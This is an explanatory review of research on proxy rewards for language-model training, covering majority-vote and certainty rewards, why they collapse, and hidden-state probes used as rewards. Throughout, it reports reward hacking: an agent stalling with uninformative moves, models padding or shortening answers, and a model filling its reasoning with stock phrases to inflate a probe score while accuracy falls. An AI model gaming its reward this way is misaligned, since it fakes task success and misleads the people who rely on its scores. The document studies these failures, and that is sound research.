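In the cup example, the same guess on the same evidence can receive quite different rewards depending on φ, as two sets of invented values show. If the agent is careless with two cups left, so that φ is 0.6 there, but makes no mistakes once a single cup remains, a guess receives about −12.5 instead of −7.4. If φ is instead 1 with two cups left and 0.6 with one, because the agent often misreads evidence that settles the question, a guess receives only about −2.5. The penalty shrinks because gathering evidence is worth less to an agent that often misreads it.

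Sin and colleagues found that one model learned to exploit the reward by putting off its answer with steps that revealed nothing, such as turning on the spot in the maze. The exact posterior didn't prevent this reward hacking because the penalty for a wasted step was too small. A low φ can make the problem worse by lowering the value of answering. They retrained the model with φ fixed at 1, a larger penalty for wasted steps, and the teacher's own turns as extra examples. The share of steps that added evidence in HiddenGames rose from 21.2% to 28.0%, but accuracy on the three benchmarks changed by +1.6, −0.2 and +2.9 points, and only the +2.9 gain was statistically significant. Because they made all three training changes together, it is unclear how much φ contributed.

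The exact posterior measures what the evidence supports, which may differ from what the agent has understood. After training, agents gave wrong answers despite having sufficient evidence in 10% to 15% of episodes, compared with 2% to 4% before training. Some increase was likely, since agents now had sufficient evidence in many more episodes. But in HiddenGames, trained agents were less accurate than untrained ones when they had sufficient evidence. They also left 19% of HiddenGames episodes unanswered, up from 7% before training. Almost all of these were in MineSweeper, where they kept playing without learning anything new.

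### A sampled reward checked against an exact one

When the exact posterior takes too much computation to use in training, researchers can compute it in a small test case and check whether an approximation leads to the same behaviour. *Bayesian Sequential Optimal Experimental Design for Single-Pixel Imaging using Reinforcement Learning* (Obando, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for a camera with only one light sensor. The camera projects a pattern of light onto a scene and records the total brightness of the returning light. The policy chooses each pattern, and its reward is the expected information gain, or expected fall in entropy.

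In the test case, exactly one of M pixels is bright, and there is no noise. Each measurement then answers a yes-or-no question: is the bright pixel among those lit? If the pattern lights s pixels, the expected information gain is

(s/M) log₂(M/s) + ((M − s)/M) log₂(M/(M − s)).

With 16 pixels, lighting one gains about 0.34 bits and lighting eight gains one bit, the maximum. The best strategy is therefore to light half of the remaining candidates each time, which finds the bright pixel in four measurements.

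The sampled reward replaces this formula with a simulation. The program draws one image from the posterior as the truth, then draws several more and computes the fraction that would give the same reading. The reward is minus the logarithm of that fraction. If the pattern lights half of the candidates, about half of the images match and the reward is around one bit. The reward is close to zero if the pattern lights a single pixel, because nearly all of the images usually match.

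Obando and colleagues trained policies to choose two patterns in a row, and repeated each experiment 100 times from different starting weights. Policies trained on the sampled reward reached the best possible information gain, whether the program drew 2 images or 32. Only those trained with 2 images learned more slowly than policies trained on the exact reward. In a separate test with exact rewards, the policy could learn the best strategy when its input was a single sampled image instead of the full posterior, but it needed more training.

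The approximation probably worked because the program drew new images for each reward. A pattern that scored too high once would often score lower the next time, so the errors largely averaged out over training. A frozen reward model, by contrast, overrates the same outputs every time, so a policy can learn to produce them.

Training fell short of the best strategy only when the same two images served as both the policy's input and the basis for its reward. Obando and colleagues attribute this to too few training episodes. Another possible reason is that the policy could see the images that would determine its reward, so the errors were no longer independent of its choices. With four or more shared images, the policies learned about as well as before.

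In all of these tests, the sampled images came from the correct posterior. Larger imaging problems may need a learned or approximate posterior, and if that posterior is systematically wrong, drawing more samples won't correct the error.

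## Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

Delta-Belief-RL needs the hidden word, and RLVB needs a list of every possible answer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the standard way to train models on mathematics and code, similarly needs an answer key or tests so that a program can check each solution. Answer keys are expensive, and there may be nobody who can write them for problems that experts can barely solve. Unsupervised RLVR replaces the answer key with a proxy reward. The model attempts each problem several times, and the reward for each attempt is either its agreement with the other attempts or the model's certainty while writing it.

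A model's agreement with itself is some evidence that its answer is right. Correct attempts at a problem reach the same answer, while wrong ones often differ, so the most common answer can be more reliable than a single attempt. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. The model's majority answer was right 28% of the time with two attempts per problem and 38% with 32. Training a model to agree with itself could change this pattern.

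### Votes and certainty

A solution y consists of T tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At position t, the model gives each token v in its vocabulary a probability pₜ(v). The main rewards are:

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if the attempt's final answer is the most common among N attempts, otherwise 0 |
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ) |
| Token entropy | −(1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ), with H(p) = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v) |
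| Sequence probability | p₁(y₁) × p₂(y₂) × … × p_T(y_T) |
| Average log-probability | (1/T) Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ) |

Self-certainty measures how far the model's distribution over the next token is from U, the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability. Self-certainty and token entropy use the whole distribution at each position, while the last two rewards use only the tokens the model wrote.

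If a model with a vocabulary of four tokens gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 nats and the self-certainty is 0.43. If the probabilities change to 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy drops to 0.17 and the self-certainty rises to 2.08. Rewards for low entropy and for high self-certainty both go up, but neither calculation depends on which token is right. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn against treating either entropy or sequence likelihood as a probability of being correct without further calibration.

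### How a vote sharpens the model

He and colleagues start from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each output's probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. The vote pays 1 for the majority answer and 0 for everything else, so the multiplier is e^(1/β) for solutions that reach the majority answer and 1 for the rest. If the majority answer has total probability p, one full update takes it to

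p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

Suppose β = 1 and the model gives 40% of its probability to a wrong answer, 30% to the right answer, and spreads the other 30% across other answers. The wrong answer's weight becomes 0.4 × 2.718 = 1.087, and the weights add up to 1.687. After rescaling, the wrong answer has 64% and the right one 18%.

| Full updates | Wrong majority answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
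| 0 | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 64% | 18% |
| 2 | 83% | 8% |
| 3 | 93% | 3% |

If the right answer had started with the 40%, it would have climbed to 93% instead. The process amplifies whichever answer the model was already most likely to give, right or wrong, so He and colleagues call it sharpening.

The table assumes that divergence is measured from the current policy at each step, as He and colleagues do, so the reference point moves with the model and the gains compound. The usual KL penalty ties the policy to a fixed starting model, which would keep the optimum at 64% however long training went on. He and colleagues used no KL penalty in their default training runs. A real gradient step also covers only part of the distance to the optimum, so the table describes the direction of training better than its speed.

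They prove that the probability of the initial majority answer converges geometrically to 1 as this process continues. If every update reached its optimum, each one would eventually shrink the gap between that probability and 1 to e^(−1/β) of its previous size, or about 37% at β = 1. In the limit, the policy produces only solutions that end in that answer, in the same relative proportions as before training.

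The theorem needs two assumptions: the majority answer never changes, and every update makes progress. He and colleagues first state the second assumption as requiring only that the majority answer's probability rise at every step, which would allow it to level off at 70%. The proof uses a stronger version, in which each update covers at least a fixed fraction of the distance to its optimum.

To check the first assumption, they trained on four problems separately, with 1,024 attempts per vote. The most common answer never changed, and within 50 steps its share grew from 7–15% to at least 98.5%. But their ordinary runs used only eight attempts per vote. With the 40–30 split above, and assuming no other answer gets many votes, the right answer would beat the wrong one in about 29% of eight-attempt votes and tie with it in another 16%. So when the margin is narrow, training can sometimes, by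 chance, make the right answer the model's most common one.

For the other rewards, He and colleagues give only a proof sketch. The sketch doesn't apply to self-certainty, because a more probable output doesn't always have higher self-certainty.

### Early gains and later collapse

In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model with no instruction tuning, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. One run based rewards on majority votes and another on the true answers. On three sets of competition problems, the vote-trained model at first matched or beat the other one. Later, its vote reward kept rising while its test accuracy fell, as did the share of rewards that agreed with the true answers.

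He and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by varying the sampling temperature, the size of each update batch, the KL penalty and the number of attempts for each of five rewards. With the vote reward, a KL penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. The model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 attempts per vote and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer lasted for a full pass through the data. If unreliable votes were to blame, more attempts should have delayed the collapse, since larger votes are more reliable. He and colleagues suggest that larger votes also strengthen the pull toward the majority answer. With the most stable combination of settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes.

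They call the collapse inevitable, which is slightly more than their results support. Self-certainty stayed stable for every number of attempts they tried, though it improved the model very little. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on worked reasoning, kept more than 80% of its vote rewards correct throughout its run, though it might have collapsed later. At the other extreme, the base version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40.

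He and colleagues turn these differences into a test of how much a model will gain from ordinary training on true answers. They record the step at which fewer than 1% of the model's vote rewards are correct, and find that models that reach this step later gain more. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than ordinary training. Their claim that it needs no true answers seems to conflict with their definition, which counts a vote reward as correct only if it matches the reward from the true answer.

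### Short answers, repetition and slow decline

The five rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding sequence probability produced very short answers, because each extra token multiplies the score by a number below 1 and so lowers it.

Token entropy and average log-probability are divided by length, which removes this penalty but lets the model raise its reward by padding. Suppose a 100-token solution has an average log-probability of −0.5. If the model adds 100 repetitive tokens that it predicts almost perfectly, at −0.01 each, the average rises to about −0.26. Training on either reward led to repetitive text.

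Majority voting and self-certainty declined more slowly. A vote looks only at the final answer, so neither brevity nor repetition earns anything by itself.

Results on programming problems cast doubt on He and colleagues' expectation that dividing by length would reduce the bias towards short answers. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained the same DeepSeek model on 6,753 programming problems with four certainty rewards, all averaged over length. Its responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 by step 100 and became more repetitive. A model that learned from test results still wrote about 5,300 tokens. Averaging removes the direct reward for brevity, but the model can still raise its reward by dropping the exploratory reasoning where its next token is hard to predict.

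### Wrong votes that help other problems

To see whether early gains come from correcting mistakes, He and colleagues trained a model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, for 100 rounds each. The reward was the average log-probability. They tracked the answer the model gives when it always picks its most probable next token. In 22 cases that answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and training only increased the model's confidence in it. Of the other three answers, two went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong.

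We would expect this from the theorem, but other results fit it less well. The researchers took six problems on which the highest-scoring attempt was usually wrong and trained a model on each. The answers to two problems outside the training set went from wrong to right. The same two had also become right in the earlier experiment, so they may have been unusually easy to fix.

A stronger result comes from training on AIME 2024 itself, without its answers. If training only made the model give its initial majority answer to each problem more often, its average accuracy could not exceed the untrained model's majority-vote accuracy. That limit, measured with 1,024 attempts per vote, was 37.3% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 50.8% for a 7-billion one. After training, single attempts were right 48.9% and 68.1% of the time. Both results are well above the limit, though the difference is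 only about three and a half problems out of 30 for the smaller model and five for the larger. They are still compatible with the theory Kwiatkowski and colleagues summarise, in which self-rewarding can only sharpen what the base model already covers, because a model can cover a right answer without giving it a majority.

Training on one problem must therefore affect the model's answers to others. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured this effect by comparing the weight updates that votes and true answers produce from the same attempts. All problems share one set of weights, and in a batch of ordinary size, a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. The other problems in the batch account for the rest. In one batch, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer, yet the vote-based update made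 right answers more likely on 82% of them.

The harm from wrong votes depends on how they add up across problems. Contributions that point in a common direction grow in proportion to the number of problems, while unrelated errors grow only with its square root. Going from one problem to 100 makes the useful signal 100 times as large but the errors only about 10 times as large. After correcting for the noise of sampling a limited number of problems, Wilson and colleagues found that the vote update and the true-answer update pointed the same way on five models, to within measurement error.

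They also deliberately corrupted the true-answer rewards. Flipping 30% of them at random shortened the expected update to 40% of its length but kept its direction. Flipping the same share by a rule that targeted the longest correct and shortest incorrect responses destroyed the direction. Whether the errors share a pattern therefore matters more than how many there are. The match with true answers also holds only for a single update, and training on true answers ended ahead over a full run.

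### Small sets and test-time training

He et al. repeated vote training on random subsets of DAPO-17k with between 32 and 16,384 problems. Every run had 600 steps of 32 problems each. Training was stable with up to 128 problems, but the model hacked its reward whenever there were 512 or more. They repeated the runs on 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds. None of the 32-problem runs collapsed, and all of the 512-problem runs did.

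They attribute the difference to local memorisation. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the policy had moved by a KL divergence of only 0.057, about half the figure for 512 problems. The training algorithm probably contributes too, because it compares the rewards for eight attempts at the same problem. Once all eight agree, they get the same reward, and the update from that problem is zero. Over 600 steps, the model sees each problem 600 times if there are 32 of them, but only about once if there are 16,384. With 32 problems, its attempts soon agree on every problem, and it mostly stops learning.

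This makes small sets suitable for test-time training, in which the model trains on the questions it has to answer, without seeing the answers. Training on the 40 competition problems of AMC 2023 improved accuracy there and on AIME 2024, with no collapse. In an adversarial test, He and colleagues trained the model on 32 problems for which its majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 steps, none of the votes was correct, but accuracy on both competitions had improved. Jin and colleagues found that test-time training also helped somewhat on code, but there it only slowed the collapse.

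### Why more problems can be worse

When a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself, more training data makes it less safe to optimise, whereas in most of machine learning more data makes a model safer to optimise. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) uses a simple model to show why.

Take a problem with two possible answers, + and −. Let p be the probability of + and z its log-odds, so that p = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The learner draws three answers and rewards those in the majority. A + answer wins unless both of the others are −, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)². A − answer wins with probability 1 − p². The difference between the two is 2p − 1, and the average push on z works out as

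F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The push is zero at p = 0.5, rises to 0.048 at p = 0.6, peaks at 0.096 near p = 0.79, and falls to 0.010 at p = 0.99. Below p = 0.5, the push is negative. So on each problem taken alone, the model drifts towards the answer it already prefers, and the drift slows as the model nears certainty.

Now let N problems share one parameter:

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv.

Here uᵢ belongs to problem i alone, while v moves every problem's answer the same way, as a general preference for a particular format or number would. The coupling λ sets how strongly. With N problems, each uᵢ receives a share of 1/N of the training signal, but v collects from all of them. If η is the step size, then on average

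rate of change of zᵢ = η · [F(zᵢ)/N + λ² · (average F over all problems)].

The coupling appears squared because it scales both the signal flowing into v and the effect of v on each answer.

Start with half the problems leaning towards + and half towards −, all equally strongly, with log-odds of a or −a. The pushes cancel, so v should stay where it is. But sampling noise will shift all the answers slightly towards, say, +, by an amount w. The + problems are now at a + w and the − problems at −a + w, and the average push becomes

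½ [F(a + w) − F(a − w)] ≈ F′(a) · w,

where F′ is the slope of F. While the problems are undecided, the slope is positive, and the shift feeds on itself. This lasts as long as a is below 1.317, which means that each problem gives its preferred answer less than 79% probability. Beyond that point the slope is negative and the shift dies away.

The outcome depends on a race. Each problem is sharpening its way out of the danger zone at a speed of ηF(a)/N, while the shared shift grows at a rate that doesn't depend on N. More problems mean slower individual sharpening, which gives the shift more time to grow. Dividing one rate by the other and adding up the growth until a reaches 1.317 shows that the shift multiplies by exp(Λ), with

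Λ = λ² N ln(F*/F(a)),

where F* = 0.096 is the peak push and a now stands for the initial confidence. If noise starts the shift off at size δ, the outnumbered answers flip once δ · exp(Λ) is around 1. That gives a critical number of problems:

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² ln(F*/F(a))).

With noise of 0.01, a coupling of 0.2 and an initial confidence of 0.5, the preferred answer to each problem has a 62% probability. Then F(a) = 0.622 × 0.378 × 0.245 = 0.0576, and ln(0.0962/0.0576) = 0.514. The numerator is ln 100 = 4.605 and the denominator is 0.04 × 0.514 = 0.0206, so the critical size is about 224 problems.

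Halving the coupling would quadruple this number. Raising the initial confidence to 1.0 (a 73% probability) would increase it to about 2,000. A model that starts above 1.317 has no critical size. Batch size matters only through the logarithm of the noise.

The formula is an approximation and overestimates the threshold. When Ding solved the model's noise-free equations numerically for the same three values, the threshold was about 175. In simulations with real sampling noise, it was about 100 for this coupling and confidence. The formula more accurately predicted how the threshold scales with coupling. As Ding raised the coupling from 0.035 to 0.28, the threshold fell from 5,750 problems to 60, close to the predicted inverse square. In runs that collapsed, the vote reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, because the model ended up giving the same answer to every problem.

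A threshold of this kind would explain the change He and colleagues saw between 128 and 512 problems. But Ding tested no pretrained language model, and nobody has measured the coupling in one, so the agreement is only qualitative. Ding's account also seems compatible with Wilson and colleagues' finding that wrong votes had almost no common direction in runs that were still improving, because in Ding's model the common shift begins as noise and would be hard to detect early on. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) also models vote training with answer weights that all problems share.

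### Tests on a small network

Ding then trained small Transformers, the type of network behind language models, to decide whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. Each network first learned from labelled examples until it was between 82% and 92% accurate, and then trained on votes alone. Ding did 924 such runs.

One version of the network removed the shared direction. It ran twice, the second time with the two halves of the input swapped, and used the difference between the two outputs, so anything that shifted every output equally cancelled out. None of its 168 runs collapsed. When Ding added a strong shared coupling back in, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that, in these networks, collapse onto a single answer needs a shared direction. In the ordinary version, collapse became more common with more problems. In one case, it rose from none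 of six runs with 16 problems to all six with 512 or more. Collapse was also more common when the network started out less certain.

Predicting individual cases went less well. Ding measured the couplings in each network before vote training and used them to simulate the outcome. The method ranked risk well, rating a run that collapsed as riskier than one that didn't 87% of the time. But it predicted an average collapse rate of 46%, while the actual rate was 71%. Its predictions of whether most runs in a given set-up would collapse were right 71% of the time, while always predicting collapse would have been right 73% of the time. For one confident network, the theory predicted essentially no growth in the shared shift, but 17 of the network's 42 runs collapsed.

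Part of the trouble is that couplings change during training. Networks also have a protective coupling, in which sharpening the answer to one problem makes the network more confident in its separate answers to others. In Ding's equations, protective coupling raises the critical size and, if strong enough, removes it. In one network this coupling fell from 0.42 to 0.07 within a single pass through the data, so a measurement taken beforehand was soon out of date. However, the couplings of the ordinary networks barely changed, and their extra collapses remain unexplained.

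Ding also tried adding a bonus for keeping the answers balanced across each batch. Without the bonus, 7 of 8 runs collapsed, while none of the 24 runs with a large enough bonus did. Accuracy still fell to chance. The networks now gave + and − about equally often, but in an arbitrary pattern unrelated to the digits, because blocking the strongest shared direction had let the next strongest determine the answers.

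### Checks from outside the model

Other researchers have tried to make the votes more trustworthy. Yang and colleagues describe one method that discards uncertain votes, one that intervenes when correct answers are about to disappear from the vote, and one that looks for agreement across related versions of a question. *SpeCal* (2026) keeps the reward unchanged and adjusts how much weight each result gets in training. All of these methods still base the reward on the model's own answers, so they can reward a mistake the model makes consistently.

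He and colleagues see more promise in tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. A computer can run a program against its tests in moments, and the proof checker Lean can take seconds to verify a proof that took weeks to find. These checks stay the same when the model's weights change.

Jin and colleagues directly compared rewarding a model for certainty with rewarding it for passing tests. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the model trained on test results improved steadily, to 15.4% at step 100. The model trained with the token-entropy reward led early, peaking at 16.6% at step 30, but then declined, and the one trained with self-certainty had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. Developers would need test results to find the peak and stop there, and certainty rewards were supposed to make those results unnecessary. At step 80, with a longer response limit, the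 test-trained model scored 17.9%, compared with 14.7% for the best certainty reward. Models that began with certainty training and then switched to tests did no better than models that used tests throughout.

External checks also have limits. The tests people write can be incomplete, and models can learn to game them. Yang and colleagues point out that a proof can pass Lean's check even if the formal statement doesn't match the question someone wanted answered.

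Self-verification is a variant that uses less compute, in which the model checks its own work in a separate step. He and colleagues tested it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The model wrote an expression, then used a checklist to judge whether it was valid and reached the target, and this verdict served as the reward. Two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, reached higher accuracy this way than with the average log-probability reward. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the policy began to exploit them, but their accuracy later recovered, and the true success rate rose throughout.

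The recovery is encouraging, but the accuracy of the verdicts settled only somewhere above 50%, and the comparison left out majority voting, one of the rewards that took longer to fail. The judge also shares its weights with the policy, so it lacks the independence that makes a compiler or proof checker attractive. The judge needs some skill, too. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned with only one of two versions of the checklist, while its instruction-tuned counterpart learned with both and improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

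## Probes of a model's hidden states as rewards

Votes and certainty scores come from what a model writes or from the probabilities it gives its next token. A probe instead uses the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. Hidden states can contain information that never reaches the output. For example, they may differ between true and false statements even though the model writes both with equal confidence. Designers would like to use that information as a reward, especially where no verifier exists. Two experiments in 2026 tried this and got opposite results.

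### How a linear probe works

To build a probe for correctness, a researcher has a model attempt many problems, labels each attempt right or wrong, and saves the hidden state h from one layer at a fixed point in each attempt. A linear probe is the formula

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))),

where w · h multiplies each number in h by its own weight and adds up the results. Logistic regression adjusts w and b until p is as close as possible to 1 for right attempts and 0 for wrong ones. The language model itself doesn't change.

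The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct attempt higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can have an AUROC near 1 even if its scores are far too high or too low as probabilities.

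A high AUROC means that the hidden states contain information about the property, but not that the model uses it. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, the information may be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may ignore it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes recovered a property from trained networks well above chance even when the property was random noise that the networks didn't need for their task. Researchers therefore compare a probe with a control, such as the same probe trained on shuffled labels. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), a probe's accuracy means little without such a control.

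When a probe is used as a reward, it matters more which information the probe relies on. If correct solutions in the training data also tend to be neatly laid out, a probe can score well partly by detecting neatness, much as a reward model can by detecting length. In a discussion of the essay *it is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, one participant pointed out that a standard reward model, with its linear final layer, is itself a kind of probe. We might therefore expect probes to fail under optimisation as reward models do.

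### A near-perfect probe on arithmetic puzzles

Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford course project, tested a probe on Countdown, the number puzzle from He and colleagues' self-verification test. A verifier gives 1 for a correct equation, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one, and 0 for no readable answer. The model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, first learned to imitate worked solutions and then trained for 100 steps on the verifier's reward, which raised its success rate on a small test from 28.6% to 53.5%.

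The probe reads the hidden state at the marker that ends the model's reasoning, just before the model writes its answer. On 406 problems that the model hadn't trained on, the probe's AUROC was 0.98, up from 0.90 before training on the verifier. At random points in the reasoning, the AUROC was 0.56. The 0.98 figure pools attempts at all the problems, so it partly reflects the probe's ability to tell easy problems from hard ones. Among attempts at the same problem, the average AUROC was 0.93.

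A probe this good is useful for choosing among answers. When the model attempted each problem 16 times and the program kept the attempt with the highest probe score, accuracy rose 12.1 points, from 54.9% to 67.0%. When the program answered only the half of cases with the highest scores, 98% of its answers were right. A version of the model with 1.5 billion parameters gave similar results, with an AUROC of 0.97 and an accuracy gain of 8.6 points.

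Choosing the best of 16 is weak optimisation (at most 1.8 nats by the best-of-n formula), so most of what the probe learned about the model's usual output still holds. Even optimisation this weak can fail when the signal is worse. In *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a program chose a robot's next movements by reading features inside the robot's control network. The chosen movements scored much higher on those features than random ones, but the robot succeeded in only one of four episodes, compared with all four without the program.

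### The same probe as the reward

Yeung and Ramaswamy then replaced the verifier's reward with the probe's score and trained for another 100 steps. The verifier still scored the attempts, but only as an audit. Run A started from the model that had trained on the verifier's reward, and Run B started from the one that had only imitated solutions.

| Step | Run A: probe score | Run A: verified accuracy | Run B: probe score | Run B: verified accuracy |
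|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 40 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

In run A, the probe's score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 while verified accuracy fell from 0.57 to 0.32. Accuracy barely rose even at the start, whereas early training in the gold-model experiments brought real gains. On held-out problems, the accuracy of the model's first answer fell from 55.0% to 23.6% in run A and from 29.0% to 7.3% in run B.

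The attempts suggest that run B taught the model to use stock reasoning language whether or not its answer was correct. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted how many of seven kinds of this language each attempt contained, including "let me", "step by step", "therefore", numbered steps and claims to have verified the result. In the model trained on the verifier, 15% of attempts contained at least three kinds, and the count's correlation with correctness was 0.32. After run B, every attempt contained at least three, and the correlation had dropped to 0.03. One attempt had to reach 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68. It used each number once, as the rules require, but answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84.

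A linear probe adds up features, so more of one can make up for the absence of another. Suppose the sum inside the formula starts at −3 and gains 3 for a sound calculation and 3 for each unit of tidy style. A sound solution with one unit of style then gets a sum of 3, or a score of 0.95, and so does an unsound solution with two units of style. Stock phrases are much easier for a small model to produce than sound arithmetic, so the model learns to use them first.

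The phrase counts are strong evidence for this account, but they come only from run B. In run A, the policy learned to ramble and write many answers in one attempt, so the same probe had more than one weakness. Yeung and Ramaswamy didn't add the phrases to fixed solutions to measure their effect on the score. They suggest training a probe on right and wrong solutions rewritten in the same neutral style, but haven't tried it.

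### The steering test

Yeung and Ramaswamy tested whether the model itself uses the direction w that the probe reads. They added a multiple of w to the hidden state at the end of the reasoning, let the model continue, and compared its accuracy with the result of adding a random vector of the same size. If the model used w to get answers right, moving the hidden state along w should improve its accuracy.

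Before the probe was used as the reward, the differences at three strengths were −7, +2 and −3 percentage points, which looks like noise. After run A, they were +4, +8 and −5 points. A second direction that also predicted correctness, but was not rewarded in training, gave differences between −2 and 0 points. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that optimisation turned a direction that only predicted correctness into one that partly controls it.

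The evidence for that is weak. Each accuracy comes from only about 97 attempts, so the 8-point difference is about 1.4 standard errors if we treat the two groups as independent. Most of the difference came from the random direction, which lowered accuracy from 23.7% with no steering to 17.0%. The probe's direction raised accuracy by less than 2 points, to 25.3%.

### Keeping the verifier in the reward

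Yeung and Ramaswamy's most useful alternative multiplies the two scores:

reward = verifier × probe.

A wrong answer with a probe score of 0.99 now gets a reward of 0.099, while a right answer with a probe score of 0.6 gets 0.6. With this verifier, multiplying the two scores has almost the same effect as capping the probe's score at the verifier's. The policy can still increase its reward by adding stock phrases to right answers, but adding them to a wrong answer can't raise the reward above 0.1.

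After 100 training steps from the imitation model, performance had not collapsed. The first answer was right 61.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% after training on the verifier alone. When Yeung and Ramaswamy counted only one attempt per problem, the difference was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.18). The product therefore prevented the collapse without clearly improving on the verifier. It also needs a verifier for every attempt, so it can't be used in tasks that lack one, where a probe would be most valuable.

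In another experiment, the model wrote eight attempts per problem, and training used the verifier's reward on the four with the highest probe scores. Accuracy was 59.8%, again not a significant gain. The average number of answers per attempt fell from 1.83 to 0.91. At least 9% of attempts therefore contained no answer, although Yeung and Ramaswamy describe the change as committing early and getting it right.

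They only proposed a third design, with the code written but no training run. It keeps the verifier as the reward and uses the probe to set the baseline. Instead of subtracting the average reward of the other attempts at a problem, the program would subtract their average probe score:

advantage of attempt i = verifier score of i − average probe score of the other attempts.

Attempt i can't affect the number subtracted from its own reward, so a higher probe score doesn't increase that reward. The average update keeps the same direction as before. The probe could therefore make training less noisy, but it couldn't change the training objective.

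*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested a similar idea with a larger scorer, a frozen 7-billion-parameter network that rates each step of a mathematical solution. With these ratings as the reward, the policy stopped marking its final answers and accuracy fell by 36.5 points, to 4.3%. Adding a reward for a correct answer didn't help. When the scorer supplied only a baseline, results matched ordinary training. The combined reward may have failed because high step ratings can make up for a wrong answer when the two rewards are added, which they couldn't do if the rewards were multiplied. No experiment has compared adding and multiplying them on the same task.

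In *Drop the Act*, Parekh and Goyal (2026) used a stricter form of the product, multiplying the verifier's reward by either 1 or 0 depending on the probe's score. Their probe detects padding, meaning reasoning that continues after the model could already give the right answer. To label examples, they stopped the model after each step, made it answer, and counted every step after the first correct answer as padding. During training, a solution earned nothing if its average padding score was too high, even if its answer was right.

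They tested this on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On programming problems, a separate judge that never saw the probe's scores rated 73% of solutions free of padding, compared with 49% after ordinary training. The difference was smaller when a judge compared solutions in pairs, rating the one from ordinary training as more padded in only 57% of pairs. Final accuracy on the programming problems was 18.3%, against 21.4% for ordinary training. This difference of four problems out of 131 could be chance, but the filtering may also have contributed. Padded solutions were right more often than unpadded ones before filtering, so the filter discarded many correct solutions that training would otherwise have reinforced.

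### Training a model to correct false claims

The more successful experiment came from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Google's 12-billion-parameter model Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct its own hallucinations, or false claims presented as fact. They call the method reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR).

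First, Gemma answered about 20,000 questions that call for long, detailed replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, extracted about 65 claims from each reply and checked them with web search. Of about five million claims, 65% were supported, 23% were unsupported and the rest were unclear. Prasad and colleagues then told Gemma that each unsupported claim might be false and asked it to maintain, retract or correct the claim. Gemini graded the corrections and retractions.

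They trained four probes on these labels. One finds the claims in a text, one estimates whether a claim is false, and the other two estimate whether a correction or a retraction succeeded. The probes are small neural networks, more complex than linear probes because they can combine information from many tokens.

During training, the policy writes a reply, and the first two probes flag claims that are probably false. The policy then writes a response to each flagged claim. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes this response, and the correction or retraction probe reads the copy's hidden states. Its estimate of success becomes the reward, subject to several rules:

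- An illegible or badly formatted response earns −0.2.
- A vague response earns 0, as does one that maintains the claim.
- Other probe scores count only between 0.1 and 0.95.
- The program multiplies retraction scores by 0.65, because retracting is easier than correcting, and lowers them further if retractions exceed 40% of responses.

The last rule seems to have been needed. After 60 steps, the policy properly retracted about 50% of the false claims that the probes had flagged and corrected only 3%. By step 360, it retracted 36% and corrected 17%. The combined success rate, as graded by Gemini, rose from 17% before training to 52%.

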